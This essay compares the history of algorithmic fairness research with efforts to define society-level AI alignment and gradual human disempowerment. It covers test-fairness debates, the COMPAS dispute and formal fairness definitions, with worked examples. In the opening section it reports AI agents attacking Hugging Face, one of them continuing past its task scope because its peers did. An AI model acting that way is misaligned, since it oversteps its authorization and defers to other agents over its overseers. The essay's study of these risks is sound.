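# Algorithmic fairness as a precedent for society-level AI alignment

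## The two problems and the terms needed to compare them

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. Standard examples are a bank scoring loan applicants, an employer screening résumés and a court rating defendants by risk. Between about 2011 and 2020, researchers in the field turned fairness, a goal on which people had long disagreed, into definitions, theorems, algorithms and audits. This work is an example of formalization, which means stating a goal precisely enough to prove things about it, compute it or measure it.

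Some researchers now want to formalize a second contested goal, which is to keep societies that increasingly run on AI under the control of the people in them. Fairness is a natural case to learn from because it is recent and well documented, although people still disagree about how much formalizing it helped. Comparing the two requires defining the second goal and distinguishing it from the problem that most AI alignment research addresses.

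### Intent alignment and society-level alignment

In its narrow technical sense, alignment concerns one AI system and the person or organization that operates it. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive, so an assistant who buys apples because they think the employer likes them still counts as aligned, even if the employer would rather have oranges. The definition does not address which goals are worth having. Christiano called it extremely imprecise, because neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has a settled meaning for a machine.

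Failures of intent alignment can still be easy to recognize. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued because its peers were doing the same.

The economy, the state and culture, with AI in them, have society-level alignment as long as they continue to serve the people who live under them. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes a related distinction. It calls a system directly aligned when the system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned when its goals take into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Ted writes a program to screen résumés and removes race from the training data because he wants no racial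 bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its choices are biased. Direct alignment failed because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. It succeeds, but political polarization rises sharply, and Mark leaves it running. The system was directly aligned because it did what Mark wanted, but it was not socially aligned because it harmed other people.

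Ted's screener is also a typical case of algorithmic unfairness. Because he minded the bias, better engineering would have helped him. If he had not minded, the same program would have been a social problem, and changing it would have taken a law, a norm or public pressure. Fairness research has had to deal with both situations.

Even social alignment, though, applies to one system at a time. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not behave well as a group, and a well-behaved group need not have good effects once it interacts with human institutions. In an experiment he cites, Shen and colleagues built organizations out of AI agents trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude models. The organizations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that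 none of the experiments he collects established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so they illustrate his claim but do not prove it.

Another of his examples does not require agents to interact. Public bodies that accept comments, applications or filings have always relied on the effort of submitting them to limit their number. If AI removes nearly all of that effort, assistants that each serve their own user faithfully can together submit more than the office can handle.

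### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing it. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of this influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. Their argument would apply even if each system did what its operator asked.

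The paper begins with the reasons why institutions serve people. One is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. Firms need labour, governments need taxes from wage earners, and both need enough consent to keep operating. An institution that badly neglects the people it depends on harms itself, which keeps it roughly in line with human interests even where nobody designed it that way. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization, that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the most effective recipe for growth.

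Suppose that AI then becomes cheaper and more reliable than people at one task after another. Employers who keep people on are at a competitive disadvantage. In Duvenaud's example, once machines are better at surgery, a hospital that uses a human surgeon looks reckless, however much everyone involved likes humans. Investors have less reason to put money into universities and other forms of human training. A government whose revenue and military strength come from machines has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It may also come to see them as a source of instability, since people who live on a state income have a strong incentive to campaign for more of it.

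Something similar could happen to culture. Duvenaud points to clickbait, which the market rewards even though viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor. Giving each producer a loyal AI assistant would not change that incentive. Changes in these areas can also reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and culture shapes how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

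Several steps in this argument are open to doubt. Economists reply that comparative advantage leaves people with some work worth paying for, whatever machines can do. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks employing people may become more trouble than their work is worth. A harder objection is that people with loyal AI advisers would see the danger coming and act on it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope but doubts it would be enough, partly because people often foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, and partly because governments may refuse to let citizens have AI systems that would help them organize against the government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption.

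The historical premise probably matters most, and it is hard to test. If states also extended rights for other reasons, such as people organizing and fighting for them on principle, then the end of mass employment would remove one source of human influence and leave others in place.

### Why fairness looks like a precedent

Testing this argument, or acting on it, requires a way to tell whether people are losing influence. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, and finding the tipping points beyond which that influence is critically weak. Both tasks depend on a concept that nobody has yet defined precisely. Even for military AI alone, the paper finds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework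 that clearly defines it.

The missing concept is collective human control, the ability of people together to steer and correct the main institutions of their society. A single AI system has an operator and usually a task, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. The paper proposes understanding control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine humanity's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead places human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, on which people could be numerous and prosperous and still score low. The score depends on the choice of assessment and on moral judgments about whose influence counts, and it does not show how influence is distributed among people.

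Duvenaud considers what agency means "in some group setting" to be one of the big blockers. Proposed measures have not removed it, including the one in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) for people's everyday use of language models. Researchers are working on society-level alignment anyway. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), for example, Edelman, Tan and colleagues seek to align AI systems and institutions together.

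Fairness in automated decisions was in a roughly similar state before 2011, but the similarity has limits. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in the field's textbook, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, that scholars had been building formal models of discrimination since the 1950s and that American law already named the traits it protects. Still, people who built or bought prediction software had no agreed test to run on it. Researchers went on to propose dozens. Barocas and colleagues reduce these to three basic kinds, which exclude one another, and judge that none can establish on its own that a system is fair. The precedent therefore offers both a way to turn a vague goal into a calculation and a good deal of experience with what can go wrong in the process.

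### One hundred loan applicants

Most of the fairness debate uses a handful of statistics, which an invented example can illustrate. A hundred people apply to a bank for a loan. The bank combines what it knows about each applicant, such as income and credit history, into a single number called a score. A good score estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank then sets a threshold and lends to everyone whose score is above it.

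Approving an applicant amounts to predicting that they will repay, which statisticians call a positive. It is a true positive if the applicant repays and a false positive if the applicant defaults. Half of the applicants belong to group A and half to group B. These are protected groups if law or morality restricts unequal treatment based on the trait that separates them, such as race or sex.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
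|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, bank approves (true positives) | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Would repay, bank refuses (false negatives) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Would default, bank approves (false positives) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Would default, bank refuses (true negatives) | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| **Applicants** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 18% |

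The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here repayment. In group A it is 30 people out of 50. The gap between the groups could come from wages, past refusals of credit or the way the bank records a default, and the base rates alone are not enough to tell which.

The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the bank approves, which is 24 out of 30 in group A. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the bank approves, which is 6 out of 20. The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of approved borrowers who default, which in group A is 6 out of 30, or 20%. In symbols, let *Y* = 1 stand for repayment and *Ŷ* = 1 for approval. The true positive rate is then P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1), the probability of approval given repayment, and the false positive rate is P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0).

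Moving the threshold changes both rates in the same direction. If the bank lowers it and approves ten more people, six of whom repay, the true positive rate for all applicants rises from 72% to 84% and the false positive rate from 18% to 26%. The best threshold for the bank depends on what each mistake costs it. If the bank earns *g* from a repaid loan and loses *l* on a default, lending to someone whose chance of repaying is *p* makes sense when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). The threshold is 50% if the two amounts are equal, and 80% if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. This calculation leaves out the harm to applicants the bank wrongly refuses unless someone makes the bank count it, which is a smaller version of the problem with Mark's recommendation system.

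The lender and the applicants could describe the table differently, and both would be correct. The lender could point out that 80% of approved applicants repay in each group, so an approval is equally reliable in both. The applicants could point out that, of the people who would have repaid, the bank turns away 20% in group A and 40% in group B. This kind of disagreement drove the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. In that case the positive prediction is the unfavourable one, so a false positive hurts the defendant. Hiding group membership from the score would not reliably close such a gap, for the reason Ted discovered. Barocas and colleagues show that many features, each only slightly correlated with a group, can together identify its members with high accuracy.

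A real bank could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The arithmetic also assumes that the decision has no effect on the outcome. Barocas and colleagues give the counterexample of a school that predicts which students will drop out and then helps them, which makes the prediction less likely to come true.

### Four views of the fairness episode

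People disagree about the lesson of the work that grew out of tables like this one. Some hold that one can write a social goal as a mathematical condition that a system either meets or fails. Others stress theorems showing that plausible conditions are incompatible, and conclude that formalization forces someone to choose openly among them. Those who judge decisions by their consequences care less about parity between groups than about whether people end up better off. Critics of the whole approach object that formal definitions describe the technical tool but leave out the social system, meaning the people, rules and institutions that determine what the tool does.

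## How fairness in machine learning became a research field, 2011 to 2020

Each of these views depends partly on how one reads the field's history, which starts well before 2011. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and barred universities and other recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Employers and universities relied on standardized tests, so people soon asked whether the tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that the psychologists and statisticians who studied this question worked out much of the mathematics that computer scientists rediscovered some forty years later.

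### Test fairness, 1966 to 1976

A test resembles a prediction model. Its questions are the inputs, its score is usually a weighted sum of the answers, and the outcome is how well someone later does in college or at work. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, an American test publisher, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias. She fitted a single line that predicted college grades from test scores for all students. She called the test biased for a group if the line consistently predicted grades that were too high or too low for its members. She thought the word "unfair" might apply, particularly where the prediction was too low.

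Cleary then compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organization NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. This does not show that the test was fair, since the grades may have been more biased than the SAT, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out.

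The argument continued after Cleary's result. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests, while advocates of testing worried that interviews would let in more subjective bias. Other statisticians objected that a test could meet Cleary's standard and still make different kinds of mistakes about each group whenever base rates differed. Several proposed their own definitions of fairness, most of which applied to the decisions people made with a test, whereas Cleary's applied to the test itself. The table below applies five of the definitions to the hundred loan applicants from the earlier example.

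| Definition | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Applicants approved per applicant who would repay | 1.00 | 0.75 | None |
| Darlington, 1971 | Share approved (he stated it for scores) | 60% | 30% | Demographic parity |
| Cole, 1973 | True positive rate | 80% | 60% | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity |
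| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | True and false positive rates | 80% and 30% | 60% and 10% | Equalized odds |

The bank satisfies only Linn's definition, which Linn himself described without recommending.

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that such conflicts did not depend on a particular dataset. Under simplifying assumptions about how test scores are distributed, he rewrote the rival definitions of fairness as requirements on the correlation between group membership and test score. Suppose later success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test score. Cleary's definition then requires a correlation between group and score of 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third definition, which allows no link between group and score beyond what success accounts for, requires 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. As the test becomes less accurate, Cleary's definition permits a larger group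 difference in scores, while the third permits a smaller one.

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership. Thorndike's definition always falls between the other two, and Darlington warned that such a compromise might satisfy nobody.

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to test fairness, opening with a long article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have halted immediately afterwards. By then several participants had concluded that each definition contained a value judgment that statistics could not supply. Petersen and Novick wanted to weigh social benefits explicitly instead of using the definitions. Nancy Cole had proposed equal true positive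 rates in 1973. A review she co-wrote in 2001 concluded that three decades of research had produced no analysis able to "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness", and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

Two practical results outlasted the debate. The first was a check on individual test questions, which compares how often people of equal ability from different groups answer correctly. Test makers still use it to find questions that need a closer look. The second was race-norming, an adjustment that changed who got jobs. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group. The practice had become highly controversial by the middle of the decade, and Congress banned it in 1991.

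### From data mining to a workshop

Computer scientists came to the subject through data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. In 2008 Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini published *Discrimination-Aware Data Mining*, which described how to search records of past decisions for rules that disadvantaged a protected group.

Most machine learning researchers were not interested in fairness at first. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists at European institutions, some of whom had worked on fairness from early on. One remembered searching the web for "fair analytics" and finding only a job fair for analysts. Another said that most people in the field did not recognize the research as important for the first few years. Before about 2015, their colleagues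 cared mainly about making programs faster and able to handle more data. The early fairness researchers won some of them over by training an ordinary classifier on biased data and showing them the result.

In 2011 Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues circulated *Fairness Through Awareness*, which defined fairness as treating similar people similarly, an idea now known as individual fairness. The psychologist Robert Guion had anticipated it in the testing debate, writing in 1966 that an employer discriminates unfairly when people with equal chances of success on a job have unequal chances of getting it. In 2014 Hardt and Solon Barocas organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). It gave people from computer science, law and other disciplines a regular place to meet, but the subject remained specialized until journalists took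 it up.

### The COMPAS dispute

On 23 May 2016 the American news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation which concluded that the COMPAS reoffending score was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, denied this, and the two sides spent months arguing over the same data.

The data came from Broward County in Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial. Most defendants answer a questionnaire when the jail books them, and the software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low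 risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The reporters then looked up each person's later criminal record by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 random cases, they found errors in just under 4%. They counted someone as reoffending if the police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. They analysed 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

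| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Defendants** | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders with a low score) | 28% | 48% |
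| Share of medium and high scores that proved correct | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. The gap in false positive rates remained when the reporters counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending. The rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than before. The reporters also used a statistical model to control for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

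Northpointe replied by citing the last row of the table. Among defendants with medium or high scores, about 60% of each race went on to reoffend, so a score meant roughly the same thing regardless of race. This is called predictive parity. The company said it had designed COMPAS to have this property, and argued that a test cannot be biased if it is correct equally often for every group.

Both sides had calculated correctly. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had received a medium or high score, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people with a medium or high score had reoffended. Out of every 100 Black defendants, 51 reoffended and 49 did not, and COMPAS gave a medium or high score to 37 of the 51 and 22 of the 49. Out of every 100 white defendants, 39 reoffended and 61 did not, and COMPAS gave such a score to 21 of the 39 and 14 of the 61. About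 four in ten of these scores were therefore wrong for each race, but 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend had received one, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not.

The two kinds of statistic are easy to mix up. In December 2016, ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* stated that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with low scores. Its own table shows the opposite, with 29% of the white defendants with low scores reoffending and 35% of the Black ones. The figure that was higher for white defendants was the share of reoffenders who had received a low score.

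The data also contained an error that went unnoticed for three years. ProPublica had meant to include only people it could follow for two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had also kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they reoffended. The 998 people in the data who entered the records after April 2014 had therefore all reoffended. Without them, the base rates of reoffending fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the share of medium and high scores that proved correct falls to 55% and 49%, respectively.

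The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's holds in a weaker form, since the two shares are now slightly further apart and nearly half of the medium and high scores were wrong. Northpointe had used the same files in its reply without noticing the problem. Both sides' figures also count arrests, which depend on how the police work as well as on what people do, and no correction can remove that limit.

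The dispute, in which both sides had calculated correctly, attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ProPublica that his first thought had been "can we fix it?" He downloaded the data with Manish Raghavan and Sendhil Mullainathan, and they proved that it could not be fixed. Within months, four research teams working separately had all concluded that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates. Sam Corbett-Davies and his colleagues at Stanford wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the disagreement was at heart "a subtle ethical question". Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

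Chouldechova also reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that error rates were equal for the two races. The share of higher-risk predictions that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. This broke the predictive parity that Northpointe had defended, because a Black defendant now needed stronger evidence against him to be rated higher risk. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores after the original investigation or the research that followed.

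Darlington had proved a similar result in 1971. But his readers were specialists in testing, whereas the 2016 conflict concerned people in jail and a named company. ProPublica had also put its data online, so anyone with a new definition of fairness could try it on a real case right away.

### A conference and its subjects

Researchers held the first full conference on the subject, FAT*, in New York in February 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, sponsors the conference, which still meets every year and is now called the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

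FAccT published 224 papers at its first four meetings, 186 of them full length (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022, *Four Years of FAccT*). The field grew more than those figures show, because the large machine-learning conferences had also begun to accept fairness papers. The scientists whom Fahimi and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had once found nothing about fairness online, but now complained of "more publications than you can ever read". One of the scientists had an early fairness paper with more than 4,000 citations.

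Laufer and colleagues read the FAccT papers and sorted them by topic, allowing a paper to count under more than one. Fairness appeared in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Most of the fairness papers dealt with differences in outcomes between social groups, and few with fair procedure. The work on accountability mostly proposed technical audits or industry standards, and contained little about regulation or its enforcement. The balance shifted over the four years, with more papers from law, social science and ethics and more attention to accountability each year.

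Researchers also reused a small number of datasets. Of the 224 papers, 75 relied on a ready-made dataset and only 23 drew on original data about the world. Fourteen of the 75 used Adult Income, a set of American census records, 13 used COMPAS and eight used German Credit, a set of loan records. An error like the one Barenstein found could therefore affect a good part of the literature, and he noted that researchers had generally used ProPublica's files as they were.

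Laufer and colleagues also sent a survey to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied. With so few replies, the answers are only suggestive, and the researchers acknowledge that they began the study convinced FAccT needed more variety. Respondents gave the conference 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

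### Why the field settled on fairness

A defendant with a high COMPAS score could object to more than racial disparity. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no disparity. The county would still have been jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, and defendants would still have found the score hard to understand and challenge. These are old and serious complaints about criminal justice, and some researchers studied them, but they never united the movement as discrimination did.

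Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, helped write the field's textbook and then moved to other subjects. He calls writing it a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". To explain the field's origins, he borrows a political science theory about coalitions united more by shared beliefs than by material interests. In this case, civil rights groups, academics, journalists, progressive lawmakers and others all believed that technology should serve justice and not just profit. That belief could have led to many different campaigns, but Narayanan thinks the coalition settled on fairness because it suited each part of the coalition for a different reason.

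Fairness in machine learning appealed to computer scientists and statisticians because it was mathematically tractable. They could set aside the court or company that used a program and work on a clean problem about the program's outputs. Legal scholars found new puzzles in a mature body of law, since it was unclear exactly how rules about discrimination in hiring or lending applied to software. A campaign to redesign hiring itself would have given these scholars less to do. Businesses had a reason to pay attention because they could be liable under the same laws.

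Journalists benefited from moral intuition, because readers react to discrimination at once, while many care little about the lack of a proper appeal procedure. Academics wrote many papers on whether unequal error rates matter, but Narayanan observes that this hardly affected how the public saw COMPAS. Scholars of inequality and civil rights groups gained new attention for old problems. Bias is much easier to measure in a central program, which leaves records that anyone with access can count, than across thousands of separate human decisions. Each finding made news and created demand for further investigations. Within a few years in the middle and late 2010s, the idea that algorithms can be biased went from a fringe view to a near consensus.

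Narayanan's fifth reason is that fair algorithms seemed to offer a way around politics. Arguments about redistribution in the United States are partisan and rarely make progress, but advocates of fair algorithms could present themselves as technical experts enforcing existing law. He thinks this does not really avoid politics, because someone must still decide how strong a correction to apply and who should bear the burden. Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness methods might amount to affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. The history of race-norming supports the warning, since officials introduced it quietly as a statistical adjustment and it lasted only until the public argued about it.

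The sixth reason was that demands for fairness threatened companies less than demands for systemic reform, so companies adopted the movement's language as "AI ethics" or "responsible AI". In Narayanan's view, they also weakened the movement's demands until technical adjustments and voluntary procedures were enough to satisfy them.

Narayanan's account is one insider's reconstruction, written after he had become a critic. He admits that he is generalizing, and he does not say which of his six reasons mattered most. The earlier debate over testing offers a rough check. Its researchers also had a tractable problem, a new civil rights law and a cause with moral force, yet their work on definitions stopped after about ten years. Those three conditions may therefore better explain why such research starts than why it lasts. The later field also had a wider coalition, a supply of public data and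 companies that wanted something to adopt. These are Narayanan's last three reasons, and they may have done more to keep the field going, although two cases are too few to settle the matter.

The interviews by Fahimi and colleagues point to a more mundane cause. The researchers draw on the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer laboratories and asked what makes a research problem "doable". She concluded that the experiment, the laboratory and the outside world have to fit together, and that researchers spend much of their time making them fit by writing proposals, finding staff and dividing up tasks. Mathematical measures of fairness met this condition easily, because a computer science group could study them with its existing staff and skills and publish where it already published. Researchers could also bundle their measures into software toolkits for companies, which could show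 the results to a regulator.

Researchers found it much harder to fit in work with the people a system affects. Grants typically ran for three to five years, and when time ran short, user studies were among the first things researchers cut. One professor sent doctoral students to observe partner organizations for a few days without formal training and called the results "short ethnographic studies". Another researcher, who wanted to know how users saw a system he was designing, asked his own colleagues to stand in for them.

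Outside partners also shaped the research. A project with a bank could have built separate models to predict default over six months, a year and longer periods, but the bank's budget would not cover them. According to the researcher involved, an insurance company joined a fairness project to prepare for legislation and perhaps influence it, not necessarily because it thought its models were unfair.

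Narayanan's explanation was that computer scientists preferred clean problems. The interviews suggest an additional reason. Several interviewees said they wanted to do more socially minded research, but they kept producing measures because they had students to employ and papers to publish before the funding ended. These ten interviews cannot represent the whole field, and most of the scientists belonged to a single European project.

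## The view that a social goal can be written as a mathematical condition

Many of the people who built fairness measures thought that a precise condition for fairness would let them search for decision rules that meet it. The best evidence for this view is what they built, beginning with the 2011 definition of individual fairness. The measures also suited the budgets and skills of computer science groups, but they can still be useful.

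### A distance between people

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) makes precise the idea that similar people should be treated similarly. It assumes a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people *x* and *y*, which depends on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, two people who are alike in everything relevant to a loan are at distance 0 for that task, but they could be far apart as candidates for a nursing job.

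A decision rule *M* gives each person a probability of each possible outcome. If P(*a* | *x*) is the probability that person *x* receives outcome *a*, the distance between two people's prospects is

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) = ½ Σₐ |P(*a* | *x*) − P(*a* | *y*)|.

For a yes-or-no decision this is simply the difference between their chances of a yes. The fairness condition, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, is

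*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of people *x* and *y*.

Under this condition, two people's chances of an outcome may differ by no more than the people themselves differ. The condition uses probabilities because a fixed cutoff would treat some nearly identical people in opposite ways, making one certain to get a loan and the other certain to be refused.

Giving everyone the same chance would satisfy the condition, but it would be of little use to a bank. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision maker specify a loss *L*(*x*, *a*) from giving person *x* outcome *a*. The best fair rule solves this problem:

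minimize the average over all people *x* of Σₐ P(*a* | *x*) · *L*(*x*, *a*), subject to the fairness condition.

This is a linear program, meaning that the loss and the constraints use only sums of the unknown probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed number. Computers solve such problems efficiently. The condition must hold for every pair of applicants, and a hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs.

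Suppose a bank gains $1,000 from a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default. One applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, so lending to her earns $200 on average. Another has a 45% chance, so lending to him loses $100 on average. Without a fairness condition, the bank approves her, refuses him and expects to earn $200. If the distance between them is 0.15, the condition lets their chances of approval differ by at most 15 percentage points. The best rule then approves her for certain and him 85% of the time, which earns $115 on average. The condition costs the bank $85, and the bank can see which pair of applicants the cost comes from.

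Dwork and colleagues also proved that the condition limits how much approval rates can differ between groups. If each member of one group is paired with a member of an equally large group so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, the two groups' approval rates can differ by no more than that average. Groups that are similar for the task therefore get similar rates, while very different groups may not.

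The most contestable part of this scheme is the distance. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and did not want the company making the decisions to choose it. Their main example was [x+1], a tracking company that sorted internet users into 66 categories. The bank Capital One used the categories to decide which credit card to show first-time visitors to its site. In their scheme, the tracking company would sort people under the fairness condition, and Capital One could influence the sorting only through its loss function. If the bank then saw only a visitor's category, no later step could make two people's prospects differ by more than the distance allowed.

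*Fairness Through Awareness* proposes that the distance measuring how similar two people are should be public and open to continual refinement, because it would probably be no more than "society's current best approximation to the truth". Lenders already compare people in a similar way by credit scores, and universities by combinations of grades and test scores. In the abstract of a talk on the paper, Dwork wrote that such metrics are often hidden and that the work exposes the metric, "opening it to public debate". People who think unequal schooling conceals some students' potential could argue, for instance, that the distance should treat the strongest students of each group as similar.

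### Conditions on groups

Most researchers avoided needing a distance by comparing groups instead. The table below uses the earlier symbols, *Ŷ* = 1 for approval and *Y* = 1 for repayment, and adds *G* for a person's group and *R* for the score. Each definition requires a probability to be the same for every group *g*.

| Definition | What must be the same for every group *g* | In words |
|---|---|---|
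| Demographic parity | P(*Ŷ* = 1 ∣ *G* = *g*) | The bank approves the same share of each group. |
| Equal opportunity | P(*Ŷ* = 1 ∣ *Y* = 1, *G* = *g*) | Of the people who would repay, the bank approves the same share in each group. |
| Equalized odds | P(*Ŷ* = 1 ∣ *Y* = *y*, *G* = *g*), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0 | Each group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. |
| Calibration | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *R* = *r*, *G* = *g*), for every score *r* | Among people with the same score, the same share in each group would repay. |
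| Predictive parity | P(*Y* = 1 ∣ *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *g*) | Of the people the bank approves, the same share in each group would repay. |

Demographic parity expresses the idea that all groups have an equal claim to a good such as credit. Barocas and colleagues mention that it is also popular because it is often the easiest definition to work with mathematically. But parity doesn't limit whom the bank picks within each group. De Raaij (2026) gives an example in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, in which each of two groups has two qualified and two unqualified members. A rule that judges everyone correctly in one group and everyone wrongly in the other approves half of each and so achieves parity. Dwork and colleagues feared that a firm might do something like this on purpose, choosing weak candidates from a minority and later citing their poor results as a reason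 not to hire more people from that group.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that demographic parity can forbid perfect prediction. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, a bank that foresaw every default would approve the two groups at different rates and so violate parity. They proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Equal opportunity rests on the moral idea that people who would repay deserve the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds extends this to people who would default, so that neither wrongly refusing a loan nor wrongly granting one is more common in one group. Both definitions treat the recorded outcome as a measure of merit, so flaws in the record weaken them as tests of fairness.

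Calibration expresses the idea that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the share of people who repay, so that 70% of those with a score of 0.7 repay. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues defend this idea with the example of a weather forecaster. A year in advance, the forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. Nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be sunny, which answers the complaint the first city's mayor could make that its sunny days received a gloomier forecast than the other city's.

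Requiring calibration may not change much. Barocas and colleagues trained a model with no fairness constraint to predict income from census data, and its scores were nearly calibrated by race and by sex.

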